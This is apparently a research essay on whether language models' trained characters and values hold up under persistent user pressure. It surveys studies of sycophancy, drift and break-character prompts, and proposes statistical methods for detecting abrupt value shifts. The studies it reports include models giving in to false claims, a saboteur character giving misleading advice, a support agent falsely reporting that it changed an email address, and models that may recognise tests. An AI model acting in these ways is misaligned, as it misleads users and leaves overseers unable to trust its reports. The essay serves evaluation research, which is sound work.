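OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Between pre-training and post-training, OpenAI trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones.

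The two companies used different documents and different later training, so either difference could explain the conflict. Anthropic has applied its methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but those models changed in other ways too.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which the most obvious method had the same fault and the researchers found better methods by comparing many datasets. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that the better methods had not solved the problem by December.

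### Trained, prompted and steered characters

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published all the details of how they train a character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a complete method and used it to give three small open models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write about ten statements in the character's voice, such as one about enjoying playful banter.
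2. A larger model plays the character and answers a set of questions. Training then teaches the small model to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them.

Researchers tested how firmly 11 characters were set in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models by giving the models 500 prompts, each with one of eight added instructions to break character, such as to ignore role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which character had written each reply. Characters that existed only in a system prompt often disappeared, leaving a generic helpful assistant. Steering the activations preserved the characters much better in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. Training preserved them best on average.

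The steered replies were also less coherent. In paired comparisons, a judging model picked the trained model's reply over the steered one in 78% of cases for Llama, 82% for Gemma and 94% for Qwen.

A second test used two turns. The original model, before any character training, wrote the first reply. The trained model then continued when the user asked it to "tell me more". The classifier's F1 scores, where 1 means it identified every character correctly, show how well the trained model stayed in character despite the ordinary reply already in its context:

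| Model | Trained on the larger model's answers only | Also trained on its own reflections and conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The extra step clearly helped, though Maiya and colleagues did not include prompting or steering in this comparison.

The first test favours training in one respect. A request to answer as one's real self tells the model to drop any role, so a model that follows it will abandon a character set by a system prompt. A trained character is the model's default, so the same request doesn't require it to change. The experiment therefore shows that a trained character comes back when the user asks for the real one. It doesn't show that the character would withstand a request to become someone else, and before the attack a system prompt had been enough to replace the models' original default.

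The test also mainly measures manner. A classifier can recognise the poetic character by its metaphors, whatever values the character expresses, and Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. For example, when asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused in five different voices.

Some results suggest that training changed more than how the models sounded, though. Training them to be loving or ethical also made them less likely to choose traits such as arrogance, although the characters' written descriptions covered only the desired behaviour. Schwartz found this kind of opposition between values. Training Llama as the saboteur changed its answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 67% to 54%, probably because the character's description called for misleading advice.

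### Breadth and endurance

Most of these experiments vary the situation and keep the conversation short, so they show how widely a trained character applies, but not how long it lasts when the same user keeps pushing. Bigelow and colleagues' formula shows how much a short test can miss. Suppose two models start with log odds of 6 in favour of their trained character, and N replies that contradict it reduce the log odds by γ√N. The first model is more sensitive to its context (γ = 1.5) than the second (γ = 0.5). After one such reply, both models still strongly favour the trained character, with log odds of 4.5 and 5.5, but the log odds reach zero after 16 replies in the first model and 144 in the second.

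| Contrary replies in the context | Chance of the trained character, first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 99% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 95% | 99% |
| 16 | 50% | 98% |
| 36 | 5% | 95% |

Maiya and colleagues' two-turn test corresponds to the row with one contrary reply, where the two models' results are almost identical. After 16 contrary replies, one model has an even chance of losing its character, while the other has barely changed.

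Short tests still provide some information about how long a character lasts. In this formula, doubling the starting log odds quadruples the number of contrary replies needed to reach 50%, so training that strengthens a character at the first turn should also make it last longer. This holds only if the training leaves γ unchanged, and none of these experiments measured γ.

Some evidence from longer exchanges is less reassuring. Anthropic has used its new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Claude Sonnet 5. In Tang and colleagues' 25-turn conversations, Sonnet 5 still gave in to most of the false claims, though it might have done so even more often without the new training. A model that almost never blackmails anyone in a dilemma can evidently still give way to a persistent user.

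Written reasoning helped Tang and colleagues recognise compliance. It may become less useful for this, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real requests for personal guidance, using a classifier that checked, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged. According to the results Willison quotes, 9% of conversations included sycophantic behaviour, but the rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These subjects resemble the emotional and philosophical conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw the most drift. The percentages count whole conversations, so they don't show whether Claude gave in at the first objection or the twentieth.

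## How to test whether a model's values hold

Besides counting how many conversations end with a model giving way, a better test measures, in the same conversations, when the model gives way, whether the change lasts and whether the user gave it a good reason. For example, a researcher might test whether an assistant that usually puts self-direction ahead of security keeps that priority while a user argues for ten turns that the town should put cameras in its parks.

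### Questions and choices

The researcher first needs to know how much the answers vary when nobody is trying to change them. That means asking every question many times in an empty context, and in several wordings. Wang and Koch had a model reword a sample of their moral dilemmas in two ways. The most likely answer was the same for the original and both rewordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, depending on the model being tested. But rewording had little effect on the order of the dilemmas when they were ranked by how far a model leaned toward one side rather than the other. A score that combines many questions should therefore be steadier than any single answer.

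A model whose answers vary little when requests are repeated or slightly altered may still give way under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models classify texts, for example as safe or unsafe. It repeated the requests, added random characters to the instructions and swapped the order of arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest model in these tests, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pushback.

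The questions should cover more than the subject of the conversation:

| Subject of the question | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cameras in parks | The model's stance on cameras has shifted |
| Security against self-direction in medicine, travel or schools | The priority itself has shifted |
| Benevolence against achievement | The shift has spread to values that nobody mentioned |
| Plain facts | The model has become less accurate or more agreeable |

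A yes should favour security in half of the questions and self-direction in the other half, so that a growing tendency to agree cancels out. Ding and colleagues included factual questions in their study of coding sessions, and nearly all models' answers to these hardly changed. This helped show that the shift in manner was not a general breakdown.

Tests should measure a model's actions separately from what it says. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models on factual questions. They then had the models act as support agents who were allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system had verified the customer. Five models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, had given up correct answers in at least 96% of the factual conversations. Ministral 8B told 20% of verified customers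 that it had made the change when it had not, so researchers should record the action rather than the model's account of it.

Those agents had an explicit rule to follow. A test of values needs choices that no rule settles, such as how long a home security system should keep recordings of visitors.

As in the study of coding sessions, the researcher asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation, and can therefore collect hundreds of answers at every turn.

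### Conversations to compare

Long contexts can make a model's answers worse even without any pressure. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn dialogues that required tracking things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. GPT-4o-mini's repeated replies also became more alike, so a check of their similarity would have missed the failure.

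Comparisons of equal length can separate effects like this from the effect of the user's pressure:

| Comparison | Explanation under test |
|---|---|
| Meaningless filler | Any long context changes the answers |
| A neutral conversation about cameras | The topic changes them |
| The same exchanges in shuffled order | The content matters, but not the order of events |
| A user who argues for self-direction | The model drifts the same way whatever the user wants |

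Comparing different contexts can help show what caused a shift. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, then asked the model to ignore this and answer from knowledge. Across seven small open models, the probability of the wrong answer was still 30 percentage points higher, on average, than in a clean context. A neutral conversation made almost no difference. Contexts that contained the wrong answer without the user's insistence raised its probability by 5 to 17 points, so mentioning the answer explains only part of the effect.

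Models also change some correct answers when the user only asks them to double-check. Basta and colleagues found that this happened with up to 21% of correct answers, depending on the model.

The user's messages can follow a fixed script or respond to the model. *SPINE* showed that a capable simulated user who adapts to the replies exposes more failures than a fixed script, but the pressure then differs between conversations. One compromise is to let an adaptive user find the messages that expose failures, then replay those messages in every later run. However, a replayed message may not answer what the model has just written.

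The researcher should run each kind of conversation many times, because the model's replies will differ between runs. The researcher should also keep each run's scores separate, because averaging runs that shift abruptly at different points can make the change look gradual.

### A step or a slope

The scores below are invented. Each is the percentage of 400 answers that put self-direction ahead of security, with the answers collected from copies at that turn. Sampling error alone would give each score a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points.

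| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 82 | 78 | 80 | 76 | 79 | 81 | 44 | 40 | 46 | 42 |
| Conversation B | 81 | 78 | 70 | 69 | 62 | 60 | 52 | 51 | 44 | 41 |

The researcher fits a straight line and, separately, a step to the scores from each conversation. The step has one level before the change and another after it. The researcher places the change where the step fits best, which is after turn 6 in both conversations. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the fit.

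| | Misfit of the line | Misfit of the step | BIC of the line | BIC of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 876 | 43 | 49.3 | 21.6 |
| Conversation B | 19 | 436 | 11.1 | 44.7 |

The misfit alone slightly favours the step, which has three adjustable numbers (two levels and a position) while the line has two. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for each one. Leaving out terms that are the same for both fits, it is

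N ln(E/N) + k ln N,

where N is the number of scores, E the misfit and k the number of adjustable numbers. Lower is better, so A looks like a step and B like a slope.

Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, used the same criterion to look for sudden changes in 362 years of English temperatures. They warn that fitting only steps can make a steady trend look like a series of jumps. They avoided AIC, a more lenient criterion, because it often finds too many changes. Wang and Koch used AIC when they found that models' willingness to move towards another view falls beyond a certain distance. They compared a straight line with a line that has one bend, so their result doesn't show a jump.

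Comparing the step only with a straight line is also a weak test. The researcher should also fit a ramp, which stays at one level, falls over some number of turns and then stays at a lower level. The length of the best-fitting ramp estimates how abrupt the change was. In conversation A, a two-turn ramp starting at turn 6 would put the score at turn 7 near 61, but the actual score was 44.

Psychotherapy researchers have a simpler rule for finding sudden improvements in one patient's scores. *suddengains* (Wiedemann, Thew and colleagues, 2020) describes its three criteria. The change between two sessions must be large in absolute terms, at least 25% of the earlier score, and large compared with the fluctuation around it. To meet the last criterion, the mean of the three scores before the change and the mean of the three after it must differ by more than 2.776 times their pooled standard deviation.

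Conversation B shows how this rule can mistake a steady decline for a sudden change. Between turns 6 and 7 the score falls by 8 points, more than the 7 or so that sampling error would usually produce. The means before and after differ by 14.7 points, above the threshold of 12.6. The fall doesn't count as sudden only because it is 13%, and the rule requires 25%. Wiedemann and colleagues note that some studies leave out the 25% criterion. Researchers have also found "sudden gains" in patients who received a placebo and in simulated data.

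Testing every possible position for the step also raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten scores have nine possible positions between them. If the nine tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 37% of conversations with no change would produce at least one. The tests use the same scores, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

The remedy is to repeat the whole search on data that contain no jump. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends simulating such data from a model fitted without breaks. For conversation A, the researcher would simulate thousands of conversations that follow the straight line plus noise, find the best step in each, and count how often its BIC is at least 28 points better than the line's, the margin in the real data. If fewer than 5% of the simulations reached that margin, the step in the real data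 would be hard to attribute to the search.

The simulated noise must resemble the real noise. Every reply stays in the context, so scores at neighbouring turns may be correlated, and *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) notes that runs of similar errors can look like steps. The researcher can estimate this correlation from the neutral conversations, and can also run the search on them to measure false alarms. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the researcher would have to search at least 59 neutral conversations and find no jump in any of them.

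A test with more answers can detect smaller changes. Şenol calculates that the smallest fall from 80% that a simple test can reliably detect is 24 percentage points with 20 independent answers, 10 points with 120, and 5 points with 360. Checking for a change at each of 67 turns raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. Şenol proposed pooling several conversations to get more answers, but that could hide jumps that happen at different turns. Using copies of a single conversation provides more answers and avoids this problem.

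### Raising and lowering the pressure

A researcher can test for hysteresis by raising the user's insistence in small steps, lowering it through the same steps, and comparing the two scores at each level. The area between the two paths measures how much they differ. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) used this measure on agents that had an artificial mood variable outside the language model. The area was zero for an agent without the variable and grew as the researchers made the mood slower to change.

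An ordinary chat has no such variable, but old messages remain in the context and can produce what looks like hysteresis. Suppose the user sends messages with strengths 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and each one adds its strength to the log odds of favouring security, which start at −4. After the first message the log odds are −3, a probability of 5%. After the last one they are 5, a probability of 99%. The first and last messages have the same strength, but the probability is much higher after the last because the effects of all five messages have accumulated. This model does not have two stable states, whereas the cusp model does.

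Shnaidman calls the effect that remains after a user withdraws a false claim "sycophancy hysteresis", but the earlier messages still in the conversation could explain it. In those experiments, the user abruptly stopped pushing the claim. In the cases with the largest effects, the probability of the wrong answer was still 46 points too high after the user asked the model to ignore the pressure. Deleting the strongest exchange reduced the excess to 41 points, deleting the medium one as well reduced it to 28, and deleting all of them eliminated it.

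The deleted exchanges contained both the user's claims and the model's replies, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiments can't separate their effects. A control could use two versions of the conversation with identical user messages. One would keep the replies in which the model gave way, and the other would replace them with replies from a run in which it held its position. If the model then favours security equally in both, the user's old messages are enough to explain the shift. If it does so only with the original replies, its own words are sustaining the shift.

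The researcher can then continue both versions with the same neutral messages. If the scores stay apart for many turns, that would suggest hysteresis, but if they converge, it would mean that the earlier replies had only a fading influence.

### After the pressure stops

The simplest way to test whether a shift persists is to change the subject. After several turns about recipes, the researcher repeats the questions about security and compares the answers with those from a neutral conversation that also switched to recipes. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a rule that counts an improvement as reversed once half of it is gone. Applied to conversation A, where the score fell from 81 to 44, the rule would count the drop as reversed if a later score reached at least 62.5. A single high score could be noise, so it is better to require the recovery to last.

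In a harder test, the user or a second speaker responds with an argument for self-direction that human raters consider as strong as the original argument for security. The researcher also gives this counter-argument to copies of the model that never shifted, to measure how much it changes the score by itself.

Repeating the test in a fresh conversation is a useful check on the experiment, but it can't show how deep the shift was. If the weights are fixed and nothing carries over, the model must return to its original distribution of answers regardless. If the scores don't return, either the provider has changed the model, stored information has entered the new context, or the answers vary more than the researcher thought.

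When memory is on, a new conversation does not start empty. The software usually places stored statements about the user before the new question (*PersistBench*, 2026). In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then tasks to which those traits did not apply. The agents chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored details about a user also changed how models reasoned about open-ended requests for guidance.

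The researcher should read the notes the software saved and compare the new conversation with one that has neutral notes of the same length. A note that the user cares about security gives the model a reason to mention security when advising that user. If the model also gives security more weight when advising someone else, the notes have affected more than what it believes about the user.

### Good reasons and mere insistence

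*BASIL* (2025) points out that a message meant to provoke sycophancy may also contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer can be rational. Resistance to all change is therefore not a sign of good values. To tell whether a model is responding to pressure or evidence, researchers need messages that are equally insistent but differ in the quality of their arguments.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses a simulated user who makes the same three pushes in every condition. Only the opening sentence differs, and it is either a fallacy, an emotional appeal or left out. A test of values could use the same design with a sound argument in one version and an unsound one in the other, matched for length and tone. For example, both could cite crime figures from a report that the model can read, but only one would cite them correctly. The researcher should also write a sound and an unsound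 argument for self-direction, in case the model accepts any argument for the side it already prefers.

Humans who don't know the study's purpose should rate the arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models did not assess argument strength accurately.

Basta and colleagues borrowed a way to analyse such results from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of justified challenges that change the model's answer and F the share of unjustified ones that do. If z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

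d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

d′ measures how well the model distinguishes sound arguments from unsound ones, and c measures its general reluctance to change its answer. In an invented example, one model changes its answer after 98% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones, and another after 30% and 2%. Both have a d′ of 1.53, so they distinguish the arguments equally well, but the second is more reluctant to change, with a c of 1.29 compared with −1.29 for the first. Testing only unsound arguments would therefore make the second model look far better.

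In the experiments of Basta and colleagues, the user pushed the model to change its answer in the same way whether the user was right or wrong. Two GPT-6 models gave in to a mistaken user in at most 25% of conversations and had the best d′, a measure of how well a model tells correct users from mistaken ones, at between 1.5 and 1.8. When the user cited a textbook the model could not consult, five of the seven models became readier to change their answers, and four of them became worse at telling a correct user from a mistaken one. The researchers then told Llama to change an answer only for a reason that still held when it checked again. When the user claimed to be an expert, Llama's concessions to mistaken users fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%.

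Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar trade-off between models. They gave the models suggested answers, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions that came from a user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Sonnet gave in to users far more often, but it also distinguished more between a user and a more trustworthy source.

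Both experiments concerned facts, and the users in the study by Basta and colleagues never gave an argument. Questions about values may have no correct answer, so a researcher has to judge whether the reasons support the change. How far the change spreads also matters. Given accurate evidence that cameras prevent assaults, a model that responds well to reasons should think better of cameras but barely change its answers about medicine or schools, because the evidence is a poor reason to give security more weight there.

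### Errors by judges, and models that recognise a test

Researchers often use another model to judge open-ended replies. If the judge makes random errors at a constant rate, a real change looks smaller than it is. For example, if it mislabels 5% of replies in each direction, a true fall from 80% to 40% appears as a fall from 77% to 41%. Errors that depend on a reply's tone or length are worse, because they can make a change appear where there was none. A coarse scale can also make a slow decline look like a jump when replies cross the line between two grades.

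In *Jagged Judges*, trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, and repeated scripted pushback altered 25% to 71%. In a test of values, nobody argues with the judge directly, but a persuasive user in the transcript might still sway it. It is safer to show the judge only the question and the reply, without the turn number or the condition. A human will then need to read the replies that make sense only in context.

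Fixed answer options avoid much of this problem because the researcher can count the answers or read their probabilities directly. For free text, using several judges and a sample of human labels can reveal errors. Basta and colleagues had three people label 100 replies, and they agreed closely on whether a model had given way (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on how it explained the change (0.47). Researchers can also check a judging model's results against simple counts. Ding and colleagues counted hedging phrases, statements of preference and line breaks, and found the same broad shift in manner as their judging model.

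A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Shapira and colleagues told models in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, although the models understood the difference. This is evidence against explaining the effect as simply an attempt to please the user, but it doesn't settle whether the models would behave the same outside a test, because both kinds of prompt mentioned a score.

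A researcher can make the test harder to recognise. Asking each copy of the model only one question avoids a suspicious series of questions, and a choice that arises naturally in the task is less likely to reveal the test than a sudden question about values. The conversations can also start from real ones that users have agreed to share. Afterwards, the researcher can ask other copies whether the conversation looks like a test. If the values hold only in conversations that most copies identify as tests, the result shows little about how the model treats ordinary users. An answer that a conversation doesn't look like a test is less reliable, since a model might recognise a test without reporting it.
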